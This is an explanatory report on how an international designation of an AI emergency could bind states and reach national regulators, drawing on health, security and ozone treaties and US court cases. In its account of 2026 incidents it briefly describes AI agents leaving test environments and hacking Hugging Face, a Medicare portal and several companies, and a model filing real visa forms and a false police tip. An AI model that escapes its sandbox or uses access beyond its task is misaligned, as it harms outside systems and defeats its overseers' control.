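# How States Enforce an International Designation of an AI Incident or Emergency

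## What a designation is and who could issue one for AI

An international designation is a formal finding by an international or supranational body, or by several states together, that an event is an AI incident or emergency. The best-known model is the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which the head of the World Health Organization can declare. The idea took on practical importance for AI in 2026, after autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) from several American companies broke into outside computer systems during testing. Company heads, scientists and governments then asked for common definitions of an incident, shared reporting and, in some cases, a new international institution.

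A finding that an emergency exists does not by itself create a duty to respond or a power to compel anyone to act. Suppose that an agent from a company in the United States runs on computers in Ireland and disables hospital systems in Kenya, and that an international panel declares an emergency. Ireland has a duty to respond only if a treaty or other rule of law attaches that duty to the panel's finding. An Irish official can make the data centre disconnect the agent only if a law in force in Ireland gives the official that power. Ireland could therefore have a duty to respond while none of its officials has the authority to disconnect the agent. Conversely, a regulator with a suitable statute can issue a stop order, meaning a legally compulsory order to suspend, restrict, withdraw or disconnect an AI system, without waiting for any international body.

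In this example, the United States is the home state, whose law governs the developer. Ireland is the hosting state, where the computers are, and Kenya is the affected state, which suffers the harm. Kenya has the strongest reason to stop the agent but the least control over the developer or the computers.

Several legal terms help explain whether an international designation has legal force inside a state. An act is binding if it creates a legal duty for its addressee. Recommendations, guidelines and most political declarations do not create one, however firm their wording. A binding treaty rule normally places its duty on the state, not on companies, which are not parties to the treaty. Some treaty rules are self-executing, meaning that domestic courts and agencies apply them without further legislation. Others need a statute first, as is generally the case in the United Kingdom. The European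 Union is supranational, so it can make law that applies inside its member states without each of them enacting it. Elsewhere, an official needs a domestic legal basis, which is a national statute or constitutional rule that permits the action. A legislature can provide one through a statutory trigger, a provision that makes a foreign or international finding a condition for using a domestic power. A national emergency power differs because it depends on a declaration by the state's own officials under the state's own law.

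### Who could designate an AI emergency in December 2026

No international body appears to have an express mandate to designate an AI incident or emergency. The evidence is partly indirect, since the states that want such a body are still asking one another to explore the idea. An October commentary in IPS Journal, whose author worked for years at the OECD, similarly concluded that the question of who is in charge when something goes wrong with AI remains unanswered.

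The UN Security Council comes closest, on paper, to having the power to designate an AI emergency. Under the UN Charter it can determine that a situation threatens international peace, and an AI event could in principle qualify, although the Charter has no category for AI. On 23 September 2026 the Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France, which held the presidency, argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The Council's power under the Charter does not depend on that argument, but a finding about an AI event would need enough votes. Many members were wary and said the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies.

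The speakers at that meeting asked for the groundwork of a designation system. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents significant to global security. Amodei's system would need somebody to decide which incidents are significant enough, and that decision is close to a designation.

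Two days earlier, Finland and Norway had launched the most concrete institutional proposal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Leaders of 20 countries, including Finland and Norway, signed it at the launch, as did the president of the European Commission. It stayed open for signature, and the IPS Journal commentary refers to Finland, Norway and more than 20 others. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

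The Call, as worded, does not go as far as a designation. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do rather than what has happened, so a model could cross one in a laboratory without harming anyone, while a weak system could cause a disaster without crossing one. Convening states is also less than declaring an emergency, since they still have to agree on something once they meet. The IPS Journal commentary recommends going further, with mandatory risk registries and an emergency mechanism. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call binds nobody, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, and that neither the United States nor China was among the signatories at the launch.

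American opposition is the larger obstacle, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are based in the United States. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as the American broadcaster VOA reported in November.

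UN Secretary-General António Guterres has nevertheless kept pressing for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. At an AI safety summit in Barbados, he urged member states to set one up by 2027, with independent and credible oversight, according to The Brussels Times. He described the same framework to the Security Council on 24 November, but Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) mentions no deadline. He also pointed to two existing UN bodies: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country has a voice, and the Scientific Panel, which gives all countries the same evidence. The Panel has published an account of one event, the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents left their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such a shared account would help any designating body, but as Guterres describes it,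 the Panel's job is to supply evidence, not to declare emergencies.

A smaller group met in Paris on 9 November, where leaders of nine countries, including France, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, signed a declaration with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories support rapid alert systems and recognise the value of aligning their incident classifications. On an institution, they go no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". The developers promise mechanisms for shutting down model operations within their own control, so the decision to shut down stays with them. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The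 objection is sound with respect to designations, because no signatory took on a duty to act when another signatory, or all of them together, call an event an emergency.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China chose a narrower arrangement. After a summit in Washington in September, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese foreign ministry called these "AI incidents". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

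The announcement left the main terms open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the two presidents met again in November, an investor raised the same problem in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, saying that an "incident" might be a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and that it also matters who is at each end of the channel. The article also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who argued for having a channel because it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure.

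Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. China's account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Neither China's account nor Bessent's includes a definition of an incident or a time limit for notification. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

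The two governments could still use the channel to issue a designation in the sense used here, since jointly calling an event an AI emergency is a shared finding. But based on what they have published, the finding would not oblige either government to do anything, and a third country harmed by the event would have no say in it.

### Competing definitions of an AI incident

Bengio's request for a common definition addresses a real problem, because the texts now in use differ on what counts as an AI incident. The OECD's 2024 paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four harms: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment.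 It uses "AI hazard" for cases where such harm could plausibly follow but has not.

The EU's AI Act also defines incidents by the harm they cause, but sets a higher threshold. A "serious incident" is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

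*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or security measures their operator has imposed. The definition does not require harm to outsiders. An action does not count as uninstructed if an adversary directed it, for example by hiding malicious commands in text that the agent reads. The agencies also define a near-miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

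The table applies the three definitions to two events from 2026 and one invented case. In the visa episode, an Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete applications there, none of which the department processed.

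| Event | OECD "AI incident" | EU AI Act "serious incident" | US "control incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face | Arguable; turns on whether the intrusion amounts to harm to property | Doubtful; no death, injury or serious damage | Yes; the agents left the limits of their task |
| Anthropic model files visa applications | Probably not; a hazard at most | Probably not | Probably yes |
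| A criminal tricks an agent into wrecking a power grid (invented) | Yes | Yes, if the disruption is serious and irreversible | No; an adversary directed the action |

None of the three definitions is the strictest in every case. The American one covers harmless misbehaviour that the European one does not, but it leaves out a catastrophe that the European one clearly covers. A body using the AI Act's wording would probably have nothing to designate in the visa case. If it used the American wording, it could not designate the attack on the grid unless another category covered it.

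*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful general-purpose models. The Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack at all. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding, and the AI Act's own list arguably does not cover this attack.

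Even a single government can have several categories of incident. Under the joint publication, the AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or its information is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. An event can fall into both categories. NIST is considering separate guidance for cyberattacks on AI systems and for misuse or malfunction that causes harm, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

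### Who supplies the facts

A designating body can only act on events it knows about, and in several of the 2026 cases the developer knew first. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its AI agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after a newspaper asked. One of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected the incident in late September, and the police learned of it in early October.

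The United States began building a reporting system that same month. On 4 October President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications a few days later. The task force responded with a statement that developers must report incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that notification "is not optional" (translated from the Polish in RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*). The statement included no penalty. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary in the Department of War, in charge of designing the process by which laboratories alert federal officials (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of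 AI Governance*). The joint publication on control incidents followed on 16 October.

These steps differ in legal force. The joint publication is voluntary. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, it asks companies to meet any existing duties to report to CISA and to voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. The task force used the word "must", but Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. Clayton himself described mandatory reporting as still under consideration in an interview covered by MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Until Congress or an agency with the necessary statutory authority acts, the task force's demand has political weight, but its legal basis is uncertain.

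State laws impose firmer duties. California requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Laws in New York and Illinois, due to take effect at the start of 2027, set the ordinary deadline at 72 hours and use essentially the same definition. That definition is narrow, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

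More reporting may also make companies less candid. Hoefer observes that a frank report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which is useful to plaintiffs and prosecutors as well as safety researchers. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested to the Security Council that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. An outside body could use those records to check a developer's account. The American arrangements send reports to American agencies, and none of the October steps requires the US government to pass them on to an affected state or an international body.

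## When a designation binds a state under international law

A designation gets its binding force from the instrument that created the designating body, usually a treaty. The instrument's wording determines who makes the finding, what test they apply, what each state must then do and how a state can refuse. A treaty binds only the states that have joined it. No such treaty exists for AI, so the closest guides are instruments from public health, international security and environmental protection.

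### The public health emergency of international concern

The WHO's Director-General can declare a PHEIC under the International Health Regulations, which set rules for how states report and respond to disease that may cross borders. The Regulations themselves are binding. Unusually, once the WHO's assembly adopts or amends them, they enter into force for every member that does not object before a deadline.

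The state where the outbreak is must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be a PHEIC. The Director-General then decides whether the event qualifies under Article 12, which the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out with the latest changes. A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. If the Director-General and the state cannot agree within 48 hours, an Emergency Committee of outside experts hears the state's views and gives advice. The state cannot ask to postpone the meeting, and the Director-General makes the final decision even if the state objects.

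The test for a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) leaves room for judgement. In April 2019, during an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the World Health Organization's emergency committee advised against declaring one because it saw "no added benefit", although added benefit is not among the criteria in the International Health Regulations. The Director-General declared a PHEIC that July, three days after officials confirmed a case in Goma, a city with an international airport. An AI body with similarly open criteria might hesitate too, especially if a declaration would damage a large company.

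After a declaration, Article 15 requires the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which can cover travellers, cargo and other goods. They expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines a temporary recommendation as "non-binding advice". States do have binding duties under the Regulations, such as maintaining the capacity to respond to emergencies, but most apply whether or not the Director-General has declared an emergency. The assembly's 2024 amendments added a duty to help other states and the WHO on request, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources".

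Article 43 of the International Health Regulations lets a state take stricter measures than the WHO recommends, but the state must base them on scientific principles and the available evidence, and they must not restrict traffic more than a reasonable alternative would. If the state refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must inform the WHO within 48 hours and give its health reasons, unless a recommendation already covers the measure. It must review the measure within three months. The WHO can ask the state to reconsider the measure, and a state affected by it can request consultations.

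The Regulations thus require more justification from a state that exceeds the WHO's advice than from one that ignores it. Suppose an AI treaty with the same structure governed the earlier example of the agent in Ireland and the hospitals in Kenya. Kenya would have to justify blocking all traffic from the Irish data centre, while Ireland could leave the agent running without giving any reason. This structure makes sense for disease, because governments are often quick to close borders and outbreak countries may hide cases if they expect to lose trade. It would work badly for a runaway AI system, because the greater danger is that the state controlling the computers does nothing.

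Enforcement is weak even where the Regulations are binding. States must try to settle disputes by negotiation, and arbitration is compulsory only for those that have agreed to it. The 2024 amendments set up a committee on implementation, but it is "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and cannot punish anyone.

The same amendments created a higher category of PHEIC, the "pandemic emergency". It covers a communicable disease that is spreading widely in several states, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also threaten to exceed the capacity of health systems, threaten to cause substantial social or economic disruption, and require rapid international action involving the whole of government. The Director-General's recommendations remain advice even in a pandemic emergency.

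States had ten months to reject the amendments, and the United States did so on 18 July 2025, one day before its deadline. It had already begun to leave the WHO, but the State Department said the amendments would still have bound the country, according to RTHK's *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms* (2025). The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) claimed in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) that the new text would let the WHO "order global lockdowns". In FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025), experts called the claim "entirely untrue". The experts are right about the text, which still defines recommendations as non-binding advice and affirms each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws.

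The US government had taken a different view in June 2024, when the State Department described the amendments as "maintaining full respect for sovereignty of individual states", according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*. Italy also rejected the amendments, according to 9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*. They entered into force for most other states on 19 September 2025. A rejection applies only to the amendments, so it does not by itself release a state from the earlier version of the regulations.

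An AI treaty could copy this procedure's speed and lack of a veto, but to make the designation binding, it would have to replace advice with an instruction that parties "shall" carry out. It would also have to settle whose territory the event is in. The Regulations give a right to be heard to the state where the outbreak is occurring, but an AI emergency may involve separate home, hosting and affected states, each with a claim to be heard.

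### The Security Council

The UN Security Council can bind almost every state without its consent to the particular measure. When states join the UN, they agree under Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions.

The Council would normally act in two steps. It first determines under Article 39 that there is a "threat to the peace", which the Charter does not define, and can then recommend or decide on measures. The determination lets the Council use its strongest powers, but states have no new duty until it does so. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, such as interrupting economic relations and "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". Although it dates from 1945, this wording is broad enough to cover an order that states cut a data centre's network connections or stop dealing with a particular company.

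Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, duties under the Charter prevail over duties under other treaties. If the Security Council ordered Ireland to disconnect a foreign company's computers, a trade or investment treaty would not excuse Ireland from complying. In 1992, Libya relied on an aviation treaty to resist handing over two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing. The International Court of Justice found, at a preliminary stage of the case, that the duty to obey the Council prevailed.

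A state has no right to opt out of a binding Security Council decision, so its opportunity to refuse comes before the decision is adopted. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto a decision on substance by voting against it. A party to a dispute must abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on compulsory measures. The United States could therefore veto an order against an American developer, and China could veto one against a Chinese developer. France and the United Kingdom, which may host the computers or suffer the harm, also have vetoes, but they cannot use them to force through a measure that another permanent member opposes. The General Assembly can take up a matter when the Council is deadlocked, but it can only recommend action.

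The Council has already treated an event with no military cause as a threat to peace. It did so in September 2014, in Resolution 2177 on the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. But almost nothing in the resolution was compulsory. The Council called on states to lift general travel and border restrictions and urged them to follow the WHO's temporary recommendations. It formally "decided" only to keep the matter on its agenda. The following month, Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the worst-affected countries.

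To bind states, a Security Council resolution on an AI incident would have to determine that the incident was a threat to peace and "decide" that states "shall" take a specific step. Stating that the Council is acting under Chapter VII of the Charter, which contains Articles 39 and 41, would remove doubt. It is not strictly necessary, because the International Court of Justice looks at a resolution's terms, the debate behind it and the Charter provisions it invokes.

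The Council could also act before any emergency. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, it required every state to adopt laws to stop non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could require all states to give an authority the power to shut down a dangerous AI system. Such a resolution is legally possible but politically unlikely, given that the United States opposed global AI governance at the Council's September 2026 meeting. Disagreement between permanent members can delay even mild resolutions. The Council did not adopt its first resolution on COVID-19 until July 2020, after a dispute between the United States and China over whether to mention the WHO.

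### Treaty bodies that can change their members' duties

Some treaties let their members change the members' duties without a new round of ratification. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which requires states to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under Article 2(9), the parties can adjust the limits and deadlines for chemicals already on the protocol's lists, based on regular scientific and technical assessments. If they try to reach consensus and fail, a two-thirds majority of the parties voting can decide. That majority must include a majority of the voting developing countries covered by the protocol's special rules and a majority of the other voting parties.

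An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice. A state cannot reject a single adjustment as it can reject an amendment to the International Health Regulations. It can escape the adjustment completely only by leaving the protocol, which takes a year's notice. In 2007 the parties used an adjustment to bring forward the phase-out of one family of refrigerants by about a decade. In 2016 they wanted to control another family that was not yet on the protocol's lists, which required an amendment that binds only the states that ratify it.

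For AI, states could agree on a list of dangerous capabilities and on restrictions that apply to any system on the list. The parties could later tighten those restrictions by vote. A designation would then bind because the parties had accepted in advance that listing a system would trigger the restrictions. But the Montreal timetable is far too slow for an emergency. A party must submit a proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it, so a change ordinarily takes about a year, while an AI agent could do its damage in hours. The procedure is better suited to revising thresholds between emergencies. In *NRDC v. EPA*, an American court considered the separate question of whether such a decision also has force inside a state.

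### Political declarations and bilateral channels

Governments can also make a shared finding without a treaty. The signatories of the Paris Declaration could do so, as could the United States and China. Such a finding creates no duty to act, so a government that disliked it could do nothing, without even filing an objection, though it would suffer some political damage.

A document is binding if the governments behind it intended to create duties under international law, whatever its title. A court would judge their intent mainly from their words. A public promise by one government can also be binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by repeatedly announcing that it would end its atmospheric nuclear tests. The Paris signatories' promise to explore a cooperation mechanism is much too tentative to bind them.

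Two states can choose to make a bilateral channel binding. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union committed to notifying each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The state whose weapon was involved also had to make every effort to make it harmless. A similar agreement on AI could require the home state to disclose an incident and try to stop the system. The two governments would not need an international body, but they would first have to define an incident. The agreement would give no rights to a third country, such as Kenya, unless the two governments wrote them in.

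### The wording an AI treaty would need

The table contrasts two ways of drafting an AI emergency treaty. The wording is invented, but it draws on the instruments above.

| Part of the treaty | Wording that leaves states free | Wording that would bind them |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The panel may express concern about an event. | The panel shall decide within 48 hours whether an event meets the criteria in Annex 1. |
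| Duty | The panel may recommend restrictions. | Each party shall order operators in its territory to suspend the system within 24 hours. |
| Domestic powers | Parties shall cooperate in accordance with national law. | Each party shall give a national authority the legal power to issue such orders. |
| Objections | A party may decline to act. | A party may request a review but shall comply until the review ends. |
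| Duration | Parties may act for as long as they see fit. | The duty ends after 14 days unless the panel renews it. |

Without the clause on domestic powers, a government could accept the duty to suspend a system in good faith and still be unable to carry it out. The government would then be in breach of the treaty, and the system would keep running.

Stronger wording would probably also lead fewer states to join the treaty. The United States and China have the most to lose from giving an outside body the power to stop AI systems, and a treaty that they did not join would not bind them. The treaty could still be useful if enough states that host data centres joined. Ireland, for example, could accept a duty to suspend systems in Irish data centres whatever the nationality of the developer. Companies might then move their computers to states outside the treaty, but that takes time, and Ireland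 could still suspend a system that was already running there.

A short time limit would make the bargain easier to accept. The panel would have to act on incomplete evidence, and a mistaken order that lapses after two weeks does less harm than one that continues until somebody can prove it wrong.

### Proposals that copy the health model

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes the most explicit proposal to borrow from the WHO. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project, whose contributors included researchers and staff of Chinese technology companies. They argue that the world has no international mechanism that could quickly halt dangerous research or block a malicious deployment. They propose joint emergency measures, including suspending risky experiments,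 halting model deployments and freezing financial flows. They cite the WHO's Emergency Committee as a precedent.

The International Health Regulations are not a precedent for measures such as halting an experiment or freezing a bank account. The Emergency Committee advises the Director-General, who gives states non-binding advice, and neither can impose such measures. The Regulations are a good model for convening experts within days and reaching a finding over a government's objection, but the power to stop something would have to come from elsewhere.

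The framework envisages a UN platform, mandated by the General Assembly, that could gradually establish duties for states through international conventions. Those duties would have to come from the conventions, because the mandate would give the platform legitimacy but no power to command states. The framework does not specify the terms on which governments are most likely to disagree: who would trigger the emergency measures, what test they would apply, and what would happen if the home state refused.

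A more pessimistic argument, which history partly supports, is that governments will accept binding rules only after a disaster. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states adopted a treaty that requires early notification of nuclear accidents. The SARS outbreak of 2003 led to the current International Health Regulations. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism.

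A crisis does not always lead states to give up control. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations left the WHO's recommendations non-binding. The treaty adopted after Chernobyl requires states to share information but gives no outside body the power to shut down a reactor. States can also accept binding limits before the worst harm arrives, as they did to protect the ozone layer, although the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 added to the pressure. A disaster may therefore lead states fairly quickly to accept a duty to report AI incidents, but they seem much less likely to accept a duty to obey a foreign panel's stop order.

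Voluntary guidelines written before a disaster can also help governments negotiate binding rules after it. The International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on reporting radioactive releases the year before Chernobyl, and the negotiators of the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident could build on them. Agreed definitions of an AI incident, even voluntary ones, could serve the same purpose.

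### Sovereignty and the effect of non-binding findings

The main political objection to binding designations is that they take decisions away from governments that answer to voters. In rejecting the WHO amendments, Marco Rubio and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. warned of "unwarranted interference with our national sovereign right to make health policy", RTHK reported. That described the amendments poorly, but it would be a serious objection to the binding wording in the table above. Under that wording, a panel could switch off systems on which hospitals, banks or armed forces depend. Rival states might also press for a designation to damage a competitor's industry.

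But Kenya's sovereignty, including control over its own hospitals, is also at stake if an agent in Ireland disables them. A rule that leaves the decision entirely to Ireland protects Ireland's sovereignty but weakens Kenya's.

Supporters of a weaker system can reply that a nonbinding finding can still change what states do. According to *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)*, an analysis from the American Society of International Law, WHO recommendations can act as a benchmark for national measures, including the stricter ones that Article 43 allows. States can defend their measures more easily if they follow the recommendations, and have to explain any measures that go further.

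A non-binding finding could also have an indirect legal effect. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. If an international panel had publicly traced an attack to a data centre in Ireland, the Irish government would find it hard to claim ignorance. The law is unsettled on how far this rule applies to an AI agent that nobody instructed to attack.

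Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the WHO recommended against any travel or trade restriction, yet virtually all countries then used international travel measures, according to *An analysis of WHO's Temporary Recommendations on international travel and trade measures* (2023). The WHO's recommendations changed during the pandemic, so it is difficult to tell how much they influenced governments and how much governments influenced them. Habibi, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in the Stellenbosch Consensus, also describe overbroad national measures during recent PHEICs. Article 43 is binding, so states have breached the law as well as disregarded advice.

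The WHO's findings may still have had some effect, since nobody can observe what governments would have done without them. Its advice was also unusually hard to follow, because it asked frightened governments to keep their borders open. If the advice were instead to stop an AI system, affected states would probably welcome it, and many hosting states might comply to protect their reputations. A home state, however, would have to act against one of its own leading companies, possibly while a rival country's developers carried on working. The record on travel advice gives little reason to expect that advice alone would persuade it.

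## How a designation reaches national regulators

A public agency has only the powers that its country's law gives it, so a duty on Ireland to disconnect an AI agent does not automatically bind Ireland's communications regulator. If the regulator gave a data centre orders that Irish or EU law did not authorise, the owner could ask a court to cancel them and would probably win.

Constitutions differ on how much further legislation they require. Ireland's keeps international agreements out of domestic law until parliament decides otherwise. Kenya's makes every treaty the country ratifies part of Kenyan law. Under the Dutch constitution, resolutions of international institutions can also bind everyone in the Netherlands after publication, if their content is suitable. But even a Dutch regulator would need a resolution precise enough to apply. A resolution directing states to "take appropriate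 measures" against a dangerous AI system would not specify which official should act, against whom, or with what penalty.

A regulator must act on a designation only if a law that binds the regulator itself requires it to. It may act if its existing powers cover the AI system, and it can then use the designation as evidence of danger. It cannot act if its powers do not cover the system, or if its statute requires the decision to rest on something else. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defended its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars partly by arguing that regulation could weaken the President's position in climate talks. The Supreme Court rejected that reason because the Clean Air Act made the decision depend on whether the gases endanger public health or welfare. An agency that suspended an AI system mainly to support American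 diplomacy could face the same objection.

### Two American cases

In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had failed to tell 51 arrested Mexicans that they could contact their consulate. The ICJ required American courts to reconsider their convictions and sentences, even where a state's procedural rules would normally prevent that. One of the 51 was José Medellín, whom Texas had sentenced to death for murder. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum stating that state courts would give effect to the ICJ's judgment, but Texas's highest criminal court refused.

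In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled for Texas, although nobody disputed that the judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) bound the United States under international law. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's judgments, and Chief Justice John Roberts read this as a promise that governments and legislatures would act later. He found support in the Charter's only remedy for non-compliance, which is to take the matter to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. He also noted that nobody had identified a country whose courts treated ICJ judgments as directly binding.

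The Court also rejected the President's memorandum. It held that a President can use political and diplomatic means to meet an international obligation, but only Congress can turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, and the ICJ later found that the United States had breached its order to prevent the execution.

A President who wanted to comply with an AI designation would face the same limit. He could press a company to suspend its system, but the treaty alone would not let him compel it to do so. The U.S. Supreme Court has described two ways around this limit. Congress can pass a statute, as it did when it required federal courts to enforce awards by international investment tribunals as if they were final judgments of a state court. An agency can also use its existing powers. After the ICJ drew part of the maritime boundary between the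 United States and Canada in 1984, the federal agency for oceans issued a rule that followed the new line.

*NRDC v. EPA* is closer to an AI designation, because it concerned decisions by the parties to a treaty. The Montreal Protocol banned developed countries from producing or consuming the pesticide methyl bromide from 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons for critical uses in 2005. New production could supply 7,659 tons, and existing stocks had to supply the rest. The parties also decided that states should take available stocks into account when they authorised use. The EPA permitted the full amount of new production and also let non-critical users draw on the stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the Clean Air Act required the EPA to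 act consistently with the Protocol, and therefore with the parties' decisions under it.

Writing for a federal appeals court in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), Judge Randolph rejected the argument. If the decisions were law, he reasoned, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. The court avoided that constitutional problem by treating the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce by negotiation. Randolph gave the example of a fuel-saving treaty with France and Germany. If representatives of the three countries later agreed on a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit, he argued, nobody would say that American law had changed.

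Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) observed that the point about handing power to an international body attracted much of the attention at the time. The court relied on that point to read the Clean Air Act narrowly, but did not hold that Congress could never give that body's decisions legal force. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed the more limited reason that the parties' decisions could not count as interpretations of the Protocol's text, because it contained no details about the conditions for an exemption.

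The case also shows that a statute's exact wording matters. Congress had defined the Protocol to include the parties' "adjustments", but had not mentioned their other decisions. For methyl bromide, it told the EPA to follow a schedule no stricter than the one in effect on 21 October 1998. Legislators writing an AI law can likewise follow an international list as it changes or adopt the list as it stood on a certain date. A fixed list raises fewer constitutional doubts, but it cannot include emergencies that happen after that date.

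### Statutes that give effect to Security Council decisions

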